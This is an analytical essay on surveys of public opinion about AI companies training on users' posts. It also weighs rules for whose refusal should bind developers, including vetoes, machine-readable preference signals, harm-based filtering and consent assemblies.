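The privacy group noyb paid the Gallup Institute to survey 1,000 Germans aged 16 or older in June 2025, soon after Meta began training on Europeans' posts. All of them used Facebook or Instagram at least once a month, and Gallup picked them from its own online panel to match the population. noyb's *Meta KI-Training* (2025) reproduces the questions in German. The main one asked for people's opinion of the two platforms using their users' data to train AI, and offered three answers:

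| Answer | All | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| I want Instagram or Facebook to use my data for AI training | 7% | 4% | 10% |
| I don't want Instagram or Facebook to use my data for AI training | 66% | 76% | 55% |
| I don't care | 27% | 20% | 35% |

noyb put the 7% in its headline, but the 66% is more informative. Few people actively want a company to use their data, even if they would agree when asked. More than half of the Twitter users surveyed in 2016 would have let a university researcher use one of their tweets, and many of them presumably just didn't mind. A Meta user who felt that way had to choose between "I want" and "I don't care". So if Meta had asked permission, anywhere from 7% to about a third might have said yes, and more if some of the 66% were persuadable.

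The 66% figure has problems too. The answers refer to "my data", while Meta's plan covered what adults had shared publicly, and a respondent who pictured her private messages had more reason to object. The order of the questions may also have affected the result. Before giving an opinion, respondents had to say whether they had heard of the plan and whether they remembered Meta's notices about it. Most didn't remember the notices, so many had just learned that they had missed something. A similar reminder sharply raised discomfort in the 2016 survey.

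The group also had a stake in the answers. noyb's *Only 7% of users want Meta to use their personal data* (2025) reports that it had sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter and was considering a class action, worth about €137 billion if Meta owed each user €500. That interest is more likely to have affected the questions than the sample, since Gallup chose the respondents. The announcement also puts the number of Meta's 274 million EU users who hadn't heard of the plan at 68.5 million, although 27% of them would be 74 million. This error understates noyb's case, so it was probably careless. Applying a German percentage to the whole EU is a more serious problem.

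### Whose consent?

Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, found even stronger opposition. They compared 212 members of the public with 76 practitioners, who research or develop AI for a living. Among the public, 90% were against letting companies train AI without consent and 4% were in favor. Among practitioners, 64% were against and 31% in favor.

Loakman and Lin present these figures as views on training without copyright holders' consent, but the question people answered, printed in an appendix, doesn't mention copyright. It asks whether companies should be able to use "publicly available data", such as online videos and people's posts, for training "without explicit informed consent", and doesn't specify whose consent. With a post like Ana's in mind, one person might have meant consent from Ana, another from her brother and a third from the news site that quoted her.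 A novelist worried about royalties and a patient worried about the privacy of his diagnosis would both have answered no, so the 90% can't support a claim specifically about copyright or privacy.

The question is also about what companies should be able to do, not what people want for their own posts. Someone willing to share everything she has written may still think companies should ask first. "Explicit informed consent" is a high standard. People who would accept a clear notice and an easy opt-out would probably have answered no, along with people who want no training at all.

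Loakman and Lin recruited through university email lists, social media, industry contacts, Reddit and SurveySwap, a site where people fill in one another's questionnaires, and encouraged people to pass the survey on. People with strong feelings about AI are more likely to answer such a request, and the results suggest that this happened. Of the public respondents, 83% thought AI was currently having a negative effect on society, and only 10% took a favorable view of its long-term effect, compared with 17% in a Pew Research Center survey of more than 5,000 Americans that they use for comparison. Among practitioners, 33% took a favorable view, compared with 56% of Pew's experts. Some of the gap may come from geography, since most of their respondents were European. But someone who thinks AI is bad for society has a reason to oppose training on any data, and the survey can't separate that reason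 from a view about consent.

### A random sample of Canadians

The best sample comes from Canada. *2024-2025 Public Opinion Research on Privacy Issues* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2025) describes a telephone survey of 1,500 residents aged 16 or older in February and March 2025. The research firm dialed random landline and cell phone numbers, so people couldn't volunteer, though they could decline to take part. The margin of error is 2.5 percentage points. The survey found that 88% were at least somewhat concerned about the use of their personal information to train AI systems. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) reports that 42% were "extremely concerned".

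The same people were concerned about nearly every use of their data that the interviewers named, including selling or sharing it (92%), marketing profiles (91%), and decisions about things like jobs and loans (87%). The 88% figure for training therefore shows very little about concern specific to training. It may also include some mild worry. On the survey's general privacy question, the firm counted anyone who chose 3 or higher on a scale from 1 to 7 as at least somewhat concerned, though 3 is below the midpoint. If it scored the question about training the same way, the 42% at the top of the scale are better evidence of strong feeling.

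Even extreme concern isn't refusal. A mother may be extremely concerned about her child's operation and still sign the form.

The Canadian survey has an advantage over the German poll, which covered only people with accounts, because it could have reached someone like Ana's brother. He would have needed only a phone to take part, and "personal information" covers what other people post about him. The results don't show how many respondents were thinking of posts like that when they answered.

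### The terms people would accept

Questions that offer more than yes or no get more varied answers. *When Algorithms Meet Artists* covers a survey of about 250 artists, of whom 60.6% saw AI models as a threat to art workers and 81% thought developers should have to disclose in detail which art they train on. *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (2025) also gives their answers about what type of compensation they would consider fair:

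| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Payment, either a flat fee or a share of revenue | 34% |
| No compensation, but no use for profit | 22% |
| Would donate freely | 20% |
| Rejects all the listed options | 10% |
| Other answers | 14% |

One in five artists would ask for nothing, and about as many care mainly that nobody makes a profit. Many of these artists might still have said no to Loakman and Lin's question. But the question about fair compensation covered only the terms on which developers would use the art, so an artist who wanted to refuse altogether could only reject every option on the list. The answers therefore probably make artists look more willing than they are.

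Payment also suits artists better than it suits Ana. She isn't trying to earn anything from her brother's diagnosis, and a share of the revenue wouldn't make her feel better about it. *Data marketplaces can increase the willingness to share social media data* (2025) reports that effect, but its participants, all X users, imagined sharing their data with university researchers, so the result may not hold for AI companies.

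Interviews show which conditions people set for AI training when they aren't given a list to choose from. *Okay, I've Actually Softened My Take on This* (Mahinpei, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews from the summer of 2026 with 20 people who used Mastodon or Bluesky, two decentralized social networks. The interviewers described seven uses of AI on these networks, such as summarizing a feed or correcting a post's grammar. None involved training, but participants often raised it themselves as one of AI's drawbacks. One called these drawbacks "pretty indisputable" but said that a fair way of getting consent and paying for training data could "change some of [their] opinions".

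Mahinpei and colleagues found that most of their participants' judgments depended on who controlled the AI and what it was for, although news coverage often describes Bluesky's users as simply anti-AI. They chose participants partly for their different roles on the networks, and 12 of the 20 had technical experience there, so ordinary users' views may be less conditional.

Creative workers interviewed for *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025) wanted to know whether their work would train models and how long a company would keep it, including after they left the company. Their willingness to consent could change as the technology advanced, so a survey from 2025 may be a poor guide to what they will accept in 2030.

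Randomly generated scenarios, like those in the Reddit study of academic research, can show which conditions matter most. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) gave each participant 30 of them. "Training future AI models" was one of eight purposes; others included personalizing advertising. The scenarios also varied who wanted the data, whether they had asked permission, and whether they had anonymized it, so researchers can separate dislike of training from dislike of big technology companies. But the scenarios were about people's conversations with ChatGPT, which they never posted for others to read, so the answers don't carry over to public posts. Someone would need to run the same study on forum threads.

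### Japan's consultation and complaints on Reddit

Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs invited comments on AI and copyright and published 2,998 from individuals. Matsuoka, Matsumoto and colleagues (2024), in *Hierarchical Narrative Analysis*, used a language model to score each comment's attitude to generative AI from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). With a cutoff of 0.5, 2,721 comments were negative and 277 were positive. The median score was 0.01, so the model rated at least half the comments as almost entirely negative.

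That makes 91% negative, almost exactly the share that Loakman and Lin found among the public. The match does little to confirm either figure, because in both cases people largely chose whether to take part. People are much more likely to make the effort of writing to a government agency if their income seems to be at stake. If people who dislike generative AI were ten times as likely to comment as people who like it, a population split evenly between the two would produce this result. If they were thirty times as likely, only about a quarter of the population would need to dislike it. Matsuoka and colleagues acknowledge that the comments may not represent public opinion.

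A consultation like this is still useful for collecting arguments. Critics described struggling creators and called for strict enforcement or licensing, while many supporters argued from an engineering perspective that restrictions would hold back computer science. But counting the comments doesn't show how many people hold each view.

Complaints on social media have the same weakness, and people complain only about what they notice. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues at Google (2026) used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and found 575,000 that described harm or worry caused by AI. Only 8,091 of these, or 1.4%, concerned training without consent, while almost 100,000 were about minor annoyances. The low share doesn't show that training bothers few people, because a chatbot that ignores instructions annoys its users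 every day, whereas people usually learn about training by accident, if at all.

The posts are better evidence of what happens when people do find out. Rowe and colleagues paraphrase their examples so that nobody can trace the posters by searching. One person had just discovered that a platform's deal with an AI company covered two years of comments, was "completely horrified", and assumed there was no way to opt out. Another planned to leave an email provider after 20 years. A third had tried to opt out, but the company asked for screenshots showing that its models had their personal information. A fourth kept a written log of privacy settings because app updates kept resetting them. Rowe and colleagues warn that Reddit's users are younger, more often male and American, and better educated than most people. Others may find these obstacles even harder to get past.

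### Would people mind less if they knew more?

Defenders of training can argue that people object to something they don't understand. The Canadian survey partly supports this, since 67% of respondents didn't know where the personal information they share online goes or how others use it. On this view, people would object less if they were better informed.

For some people, information has the opposite effect. In the summer of 2024, for *Impressively Scary*, West, Cagiltay and colleagues (2025) showed 21 American adults two models they had extracted from the TikTok and Instagram apps. These models analyze images on the user's phone, so the study wasn't about training. TikTok's model estimated a person's age and gender whenever the camera was open, even if they weren't recording. Instagram's scored any photo a user selected on more than 500 concepts. Participants had expected the companies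 to analyze what they chose to post, and many assumed the motive was profit, but they were still uncomfortable with what they saw. Two weeks after the last interview, 8 of the 17 respondents to a follow-up survey said they had changed their behavior.

Other people become less opposed. The interviewers on Mastodon and Bluesky asked participants whether their views had changed during the conversation, and the title of their paper quotes someone whose view had softened. AI practitioners, who understand training better than almost anyone and often profit from it, were more favorable than the public in Loakman and Lin's survey, but they still opposed training without consent by about two to one. So better information would probably make some people more favorable and others less, but it seems unlikely to reverse the majority view.

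One way to find out would be to inform people first. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) proposes "consent assemblies", in which users and non-users learn about a proposed use of data, discuss it and decide together. Including non-users would give a voice to people like Ana's brother, whom polls of account holders leave out. In the paper's example, an assembly refuses to let AI developers reuse old photos because the people who uploaded them couldn't have known this technology would exist. The example is hypothetical, so it doesn't show what a real assembly would decide.

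### "Users now expect it"

As companies keep training on users' posts, more people will know about it, and companies will be able to say that users expect it. The German poll shows that this isn't evidence that users agree. Of those surveyed, 73% had heard that Meta was training on users' data, and 66% didn't want it to. The other 34% were willing or indifferent, so at least 39% of the sample must have known about the training and objected to it, which is more than half of those who knew.

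The argument from users' expectations is also circular. In the Cologne case, Meta created the expectation with a press release, and any company could do the same. If a use of people's posts were acceptable whenever they expected it, a company could justify a use that every user hated by publicizing it well enough.

The US Supreme Court noticed the same problem in *Smith v. Maryland*, a 1979 case about police recording the numbers a suspect dialed. The Court said that if the government announced on television that it would start searching homes without warrants, people might stop expecting privacy at home, but this change in expectations couldn't settle how much protection they had.

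Privacy advocates can make the same mistake. noyb argues that the 27% who hadn't heard of Meta's plan had no reasonable expectation that Meta would use their data this way. That helps its case for now, but the argument would fail if Meta advertised the plan until everyone had heard of it, even if the 66% remained as unwilling as before. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada holds that AI training must respect people's expectations, and notes that these "may shift over time". If they shift because people become resigned to training, a rule based on expectations will protect people less, even though they want training no more than before.

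Lawyers reply, with good reason, that a "reasonable" expectation is about what people are entitled to expect, not just what they predict. On that reading, an announcement isn't enough to make an expectation reasonable. Something else has to, such as the forum's norms or a real chance to refuse. That other reason would then justify the use, and "users expect it" would add little.

Expecting training does matter in one way, because people who know about it in advance can delete old posts or write less. They also avoid the shock felt by the Reddit user who learned about it two years late. A company that announces its plans therefore treats people better than one that does not.

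### Why the answers still count

Despite their many faults, the surveys are better evidence of users' views than silence or acceptance of platform terms, which would probably look the same whatever users thought about training. The German poll, by contrast, let respondents choose between "I don't care" and "I don't want".

The poll's faults would also have to be very large to reverse its result. People who objected outnumbered people who wanted training by more than nine to one, so for the two groups to be equal among Meta's German users, objectors would have to be over nine times as likely to end up in the sample. That is very hard to believe of a general-purpose panel, most of whose members presumably joined without knowing they would be asked about Meta, though it is easy to believe of the Japanese consultation, where people came forward because of the subject. The poll's wording could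 have moved some people from "don't care" to "don't want", but correcting for that probably wouldn't produce a majority in favor.

The surveys found similar views despite their different faults. noyb wanted to find objections, while many AI practitioners had a career interest in permissive rules. The Canadian firm used random phone numbers, and Loakman and Lin relied on volunteers. Canadians also report acting on general privacy concerns. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 52% had deleted or stopped using an account because of such concerns, and 78% had refused to give an organization their personal information.

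The surveys share one fault, which is that respondents give up nothing by saying no. Some of the 66% might give in if refusing meant paying a monthly fee or losing features they liked, so the surveys are a poor guide to what people would do if companies charged for refusing. The problem is less serious for Meta's European users in 2025, who could refuse for free by filling in a form. If many people refused, the harm would fall mostly on Meta and on people who use its AI, which might be worse at German or know less about life in Germany. A fairer question would mention that harm, and some people would probably change their answer.

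None of these surveys distinguished between kinds of posts. Their questions were about "my data", "publicly available data" and "personal information", and each term could include both Ana's advice on varnishing a hull and her post about the hospital. In the German poll, she would have had to give one answer for both.

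## When the parties disagree about training

Even if a developer knew what everyone wanted, that wouldn't settle whether it should train on Ana's post, because the parties disagree. Suppose the retired teacher allows training on the whole forum, hoping that chatbots will mention it to newcomers. Ana doesn't mind. Her brother has now heard about the post and wants no model to train on it. The news publisher won't allow training on its article without a paid license. Before choosing among these preferences, we should ask whether a refusal ought to bind a developer at all.

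### The argument for a veto

A veto here means a power to keep material out of training simply by refusing. The usual argument for giving people one runs like this:

1. People should be able to decide how others use their words and the facts of their lives.
2. Developers profit from people's work without asking or paying, which wrongs them.
3. Training can carry personal facts to strangers.
4. Only a veto protects people adequately against these wrongs.

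These complaints protect different people. Ana's brother wrote nothing, so he can't complain of unpaid work, and a post about varnish exposes nobody.

Autonomy is the broadest complaint and, by itself, the weakest. Publishing has never given writers a say over every use of their words, so those who defend the veto have to explain why training is different. Their explanation usually comes from one of the other complaints.

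Goetze (2024), in *AI Art is Theft*, asks what artists mean by theft when they protest against image generators. Copying a picture leaves the artist with the picture, so they can't mean that it was literally taken. Goetze concludes that they are complaining about stolen labor. The argument draws on John Locke, who held that people gain a claim to things by working on them.

Showing that a model gains from someone's work isn't enough to show that the person is owed anything. *The AI Copyright Trap* (2025) calls this mistaken inference the "if value, then (property) right" fallacy. A café next to a popular theater earns money from the theater's audience and owes the theater nothing. The complaint still feels stronger with AI than in other industries, and *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) suggests this is because a model's output can imitate the work, which makes the connection to the original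 workers easier to see.

Even if the complaint is right, it supports payment better than it supports a veto. All the creative workers who took part in *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* wanted compensation if models trained on their work. A government could arrange that without letting anyone refuse, for instance through a levy on AI companies. Payment would do little for forum members, though. If a developer split $10 billion evenly over the more than 10 trillion tokens in GPT-6 Astra's training text, a 200-token post would earn its writer at most 20 cents.

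Exposure is different because money can't make someone who knows the family forget a diagnosis that a model has repeated to them. A veto before collection would prevent this. Developers could also prevent it by reliably removing such facts themselves, which would make the veto less necessary. But outsiders can't easily check how well developers do this, so for now the veto is the safer protection.

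### Objections to a veto

*Preserving the Freedom to Learn in AI* (Perault, 2026) states the most popular objection as a principle that anyone who can legally access information may read it, analyze it and build on it. The article appeared on the website of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, but the principle is attractive regardless of its source.

Philosophers who want to restrict training have therefore looked for a reason that applies to machines but not to human readers. Bozenhard (2026), in *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training*, discusses one from James McIntyre. If creators had very strong rights over their work, like those of patent holders, human readers could still learn from it because their freedom of thought would outweigh those rights, but a model has no freedom of thought. McIntyre doubts that creators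 have rights that strong. Bozenhard points to responsibility instead. We can praise or blame a writer who borrows from others and ask her to justify what she did, but we can't do this with a model. If nobody were responsible for borrowing, people would stop caring about attribution and originality.

I don't think either reply quite works, because models don't train themselves. The people who train them have freedom of thought and can answer for their choices. Bozenhard anticipates this and worries that responsibility would then spread over too many people, but the company that chose the data is usually easy to identify. A plainer difference is how far the information can spread. Someone who reads Ana's post learns about one family and will probably forget most of it, whereas a model could repeat those facts to anyone who asks the right question. That is a reason to keep the hospital post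 out of training, but not the varnish advice.

A developer can also say that one post makes no difference. At 200 tokens, Ana's post would make up less than one part in 50 billion of a training set the size of GPT-6 Astra's. This is a good argument against paying her much, but it is an equally good argument for leaving the post out, since the developer would lose nothing noticeable.

If very large numbers of people refused, the loss would be noticeable, and it would fall on the public as well as on companies. *AI Preferences Signaling* (Badii et al., 2025), a since-expired draft for the IETF's working group, lists people who could lose from strict signals, including researchers, people with disabilities, and small developers who can't afford lawyers to work out which refusals count. One hypothetical example is a digital dictionary whose host blocks all AI systems, so that models can't help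 revive the language. Many of the other examples concern tools that read a page when a user asks, such as one that describes a website to a blind person. A veto on training alone needn't affect these tools.

Sloan, in *Is it okay*, doubts that developers could commission a collection of writing as deep and rich as what people have already written. If this is right, a universal veto would deprive developers of material they couldn't replace. It also gives the people who wrote the web, as a group, a stronger claim to a say in how it is used. Public benefit doesn't usually excuse people from procedure. A government that takes land for a railway has to show that the railway is in the public interest and compensate the owners. Companies that train on public pages usually haven't shown that the training is in the public interest or compensated the writers.

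The objection I find hardest to answer is that honoring refusals distorts the data. Reputable news sites block AI crawlers far more often than misinformation sites do, so a model that respects every block learns from a worse selection of news. Developers can license some of what they miss, and they already reshape their data heavily. The Olmo team, for example, discarded about 96% of the documents it started with. Overriding refusals also distorts the data. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), a study of queer artists who resist generative AI, describes fan fiction writers who took down their public stories and others who deliberately wrote sexually explicit ones to spoil the training data. But none of this removes the distortion that honoring refusals causes.

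It weighs less against a refusal to allow training on the hospital post than against mass refusal for pages like the varnish advice, where the people who object risk little.

### Whose refusal counts

Here is what would happen to the hospital post and the article that quotes it under seven rules, given what the parties want.

| Who or what decides | Ana's post on the forum | The article |
|---|---|---|
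| The site operator | In | Out |
| The rightsholder | In | Out, though Ana could still permit use of her own three sentences |
| The poster | In | Out |
| Anyone the page describes | Out | Out |
| The most restrictive signal | In, because nobody has sent a refusal | Out |
| The majority | Depends on who votes and on what question | Depends on the same things |
| The possible harm | Out | Out, if the quoted sentences reveal the illness |

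Letting the operator decide has the great advantage that a crawler can learn the answer before it copies anything. Bozenhard reports that McIntyre also makes a moral argument for it, that a website's owner may forbid copying by AI crawlers just as an art gallery may forbid photography on its premises. McIntyre accepts that creators often don't own the site but expects them to negotiate with whoever does. Bozenhard replies that few artists have any leverage over a prestigious gallery or a big platform. Ana might persuade a retired teacher, but she would get nowhere with Instagram. Badii and colleagues add that a large platform can hold the work of millions of people, so this rule puts a huge amount of control in one place. The brother has the least say, since the teacher has no reason to consult him.

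The rightsholder rule suits novelists and newspapers. EU law already contains a version of it, and *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* proposes a new right for copyright holders over training on their work. But copyright protects a writer's wording, not the facts. If a journalist described the brother's illness in her own words, she or her employer would own the paragraph and could license it to a developer without asking him. Some legal scholars doubt that copyright is the right tool even for artists. *ARTificial*, an essay in the *Yale Law Journal*, argues that it may be the wrong way to deal with the consequences of generative AI, and *The AI Copyright Trap* warns that it may satisfy a few powerful stakeholders while harming more vulnerable people.

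If autonomy is the reason for having a veto, the poster is the natural person to hold it. But when one of twelve people in a thread refuses, deleting only his replies leaves the others responding to missing messages, while deleting the whole thread lets him overrule eleven people. A more serious problem is that Ana's post describes her brother's life as well as her own, so she would be deciding for him too. She already did that when she posted, but telling her friends on the forum doesn't make her the right person to decide everything that happens to the information afterward.

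Ana's brother gets a say only if anyone described on a page may refuse. That seems right for a diagnosis, but it would be a terrible general rule, since a violent husband could remove his wife's account of why she left him. The right to refuse would have to be limited to private facts, and someone would have to decide which facts are private. It would also help only people who know that the page exists, and Ana's brother heard about it by luck.

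### The most restrictive signal

Keller and Thomson avoid ranking the parties. In the September 2026 version of their vocabulary, a developer that receives several statements about the same material considers each kind of use separately. If any statement disallows the use, the answer is no. If none disallows it and at least one allows it, the answer is yes. Otherwise the preference is unknown. Suppose the forum's hosting platform attaches one statement and the teacher attaches another:

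| | Training | Use in AI answers | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | No | Not stated | Yes |
| Teacher | Yes | Not stated | Yes |
| Result | Disallowed | Unknown | Allowed |

There is a good reason to follow the refusal, since wrongly including a page is harder to fix than wrongly leaving it out. But one refusal then overrides any number of permissions. Ana and the teacher may both want the hull guides included, yet a default neither chose excludes them. Badii and colleagues complain that hosting platforms already impose such defaults on people who would like to share their work. Developers can't correct for this, since they usually can't tell whose refusal they are reading.

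The rule is also less strict than it sounds. It applies only when a developer has no other way to resolve conflicts. A license can override a refusal, and Keller and Thomson don't specify who must have granted it. If Ana had managed to attach a refusal to her post and the platform then sold the forum's archive, the developer could claim that the sale overrode her refusal. The rule combines only statements about the same digital file, so the publisher's refusal doesn't apply to the forum's copy of the three sentences.

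Ana's brother wants the strictest outcome of anyone, but he has no way to send a signal, so the strictest signal never comes from him. This may be deliberate. IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026) include a remark in favor of remaining "strictly on the preferences expressed by content owners". Badii and colleagues had complained months earlier that publishers and AI developers dominated the discussion, and that it mostly concerned the rights of intellectual property holders.

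### Majorities and harms

Most of the public and most AI practitioners in Loakman and Lin's survey opposed training without consent. Because the question was about consent, not a ban, majority rule would return the decision to individuals. Respondents may also not have considered that companies in countries with looser copyright rules would have more data to train on, a drawback Loakman and Lin mention.

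A majority can reasonably set general defaults, such as whether developers need permission to use ordinary posts. But majority rule is bad at protecting people with unusual reasons to hide. For example, five thousand forum members who would each like a slightly better chatbot could outvote one sick man who wants his posts left out.

The remaining option is to base the decision on the possible harm. A developer would include varnish advice unless its writer objected, and leave out the hospital post unless the people it describes agreed. This fits contextual integrity, and it gives refusals the most weight where the case for them is strongest. It also requires a filter, which will make mistakes. Suppose a developer screens a million forum posts, of which 10,000 reveal someone's illness, and the filter catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. The developer then drops 28,800 posts,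 under 3% of the total, including 19,800 harmless ones. Another 1,000 sensitive posts still get through. Since losing harmless posts matters little, the developer could make the filter much stricter.

But a model trained without any writing by patients would be worse at talking to them, and some patients write in public so that others can learn from it. The rule would have to let them opt in. It also wouldn't help a novelist whose complaint is about not being paid. I worry most about who writes the list of sensitive subjects, because a developer would be tempted to keep it short.

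### Consent assemblies

In *From Clicks to Consensus*, Lin Kyi, Paul Gölz, Robin Berjon and Asia Biega propose that randomly chosen people should make such decisions for everyone. They call this collective consent, and the group a consent assembly. Their model is the citizens' assembly, which Ireland has used for questions such as abortion and same-sex marriage. The process would go roughly as follows:

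1. A regulator or company submits a written request that sets out what it wants to do with the data, why, and what effects this may have.
2. Organizers invite a large random sample of people and hold a lottery among those who accept. Citizens' assemblies typically invite 10,000 to 30,000 people and end up with 30 to 200 members who match the population in age, gender and so on. A consent assembly might also balance members' attitudes to privacy.
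3. Members hear from companies, regulators, lawyers and campaign groups, and question them.
4. They deliberate, and then accept the request, reject it, or accept it on conditions, such as a limit on how long a company may keep the data.
5. If at least 75% agree, the decision goes to regulators and companies as a recommendation that covers everyone.
6. When the technology or the law changes, a new group considers the question again.

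Each assembly would consider a purpose, such as training generative models, and could then set more specific rules for different kinds of company and data. It could, for example, treat hull guides differently from hospital posts.

The 75% threshold guards against narrow majorities, but it favors current practice. If 70 of 100 members wanted to refuse training, the assembly would recommend nothing and developers would continue training. Such splits may be rare, since Kyi and colleagues cite a study of earlier assemblies in which three quarters of the proposals had more than 90% agreement.

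Kyi and colleagues invented the assembly that refuses to let AI developers reuse old photos, so it would be a mistake to cite the refusal as a finding. In their story, a start-up wants to buy users' images from several platforms, which ask for an assembly because they can't trace everyone in the pictures. An outside expert reviewed the story to judge whether it was realistic. In their other example, also invented, an assembly agrees, with conditions, to let websites collect data to improve their design.

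No real assembly appears to have ruled on training with public web pages. The closest case may be *A pilot public dialogue*, which brought 22 people in Balsall Heath, Birmingham, England, to three workshops in autumn 2025 on AI that researchers train on sensitive data. The participants were optimistic about the public benefits but wanted rigorous privacy, representative training data and clearer consent, and were concerned about commercial involvement. That concern fits what UK Twitter users said about company research, but 22 people from one part of one city are a small sample to generalize from.

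Other groups have deliberated about AI more broadly. In Switzerland, 40 people spent four days on the subject and produced 20 proposals, according to the technical university EPFL (2025). The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 event in which 202 participants from across the United States and another 52 from Colorado discussed a Colorado law on automated decisions. The organizers compared the results with control groups. Anyone who runs an assembly on training data should do the same, because control groups would help to show whether learning about training changes people's minds.

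### Can others consent for you?

Strictly speaking, an assembly can't consent on the brother's behalf, because it can't waive his claims any more than Ana can. "Collective consent" is a collective decision, like a law. Kyi and colleagues compare it to democracy and to trade unions, whose members accept agreements that their representatives negotiate. We let majorities set speed limits for people who would rather drive faster, but we don't let them agree to surgery on someone's behalf. Training on varnish advice seems more like setting a speed limit, and training on a stranger's medical history more like agreeing to their surgery.

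Kyi and colleagues admit that their proposal reduces individual autonomy. To address this, they suggest separate assemblies for groups with particular concerns, such as children, and a way for individuals to opt out. The separate assemblies seem a good idea. The opt-out brings back a problem that assemblies were partly meant to avoid, which is that nobody can trace everyone in a dataset. A developer that can't find Ana's brother to ask him also won't know which pages to drop when he opts out, unless he can point to them.

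I would let an assembly's refusal bind developers, since people who would have agreed lose little by it. I would treat its acceptance only as a default, and keep out posts about matters like illness until the people they describe agree. To fit EU data protection law, which requires consent to be specific, Kyi and colleagues similarly suggest that assemblies could recommend options that individuals then accept or change.

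Who convenes the assembly also matters, because whoever picks the question and the experts can influence the answer. Kyi and colleagues want a neutral organizer, such as a regulator or a privacy group. The UK's data protection regulator has already commissioned a citizens' jury on data from devices that read brain signals. The Living Library reports that 20 members of the public met online three times in March 2026. A platform would be a poor choice. In a survey that EPFL published, 57% of respondents trusted universities and research institutes to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies and less than 2% for social media companies.

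A neutral organizer wouldn't stop a company from asking repeatedly. A company that is refused may submit an updated proposal to a new assembly, but an acceptance stands until the technology or the law changes. If each assembly had a one in five chance of accepting, a company that asked five times would have about a two in three chance of getting a yes. A waiting period between requests would help. University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* urges the UK government to set up a standing assembly on AI, and a permanent body like that might also help if it controlled its own agenda.

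It is also unclear who would obey a citizens' assembly, since assemblies usually only advise. Kyi and colleagues suggest that regulators and companies publicly explain why they depart from a recommendation, and that codes of conduct under the GDPR give decisions legal force. A developer in a country without such a law could still ignore those decisions.

They also suggest linking assemblies to internet standards. The IETF's vocabulary sets no default for pages whose preference is unknown, which are most of the web. An assembly could set one, and it could treat posts about illness differently from posts about varnish. Developers that adopted this default would leave out the post about Ana's brother even if he had never heard of it.
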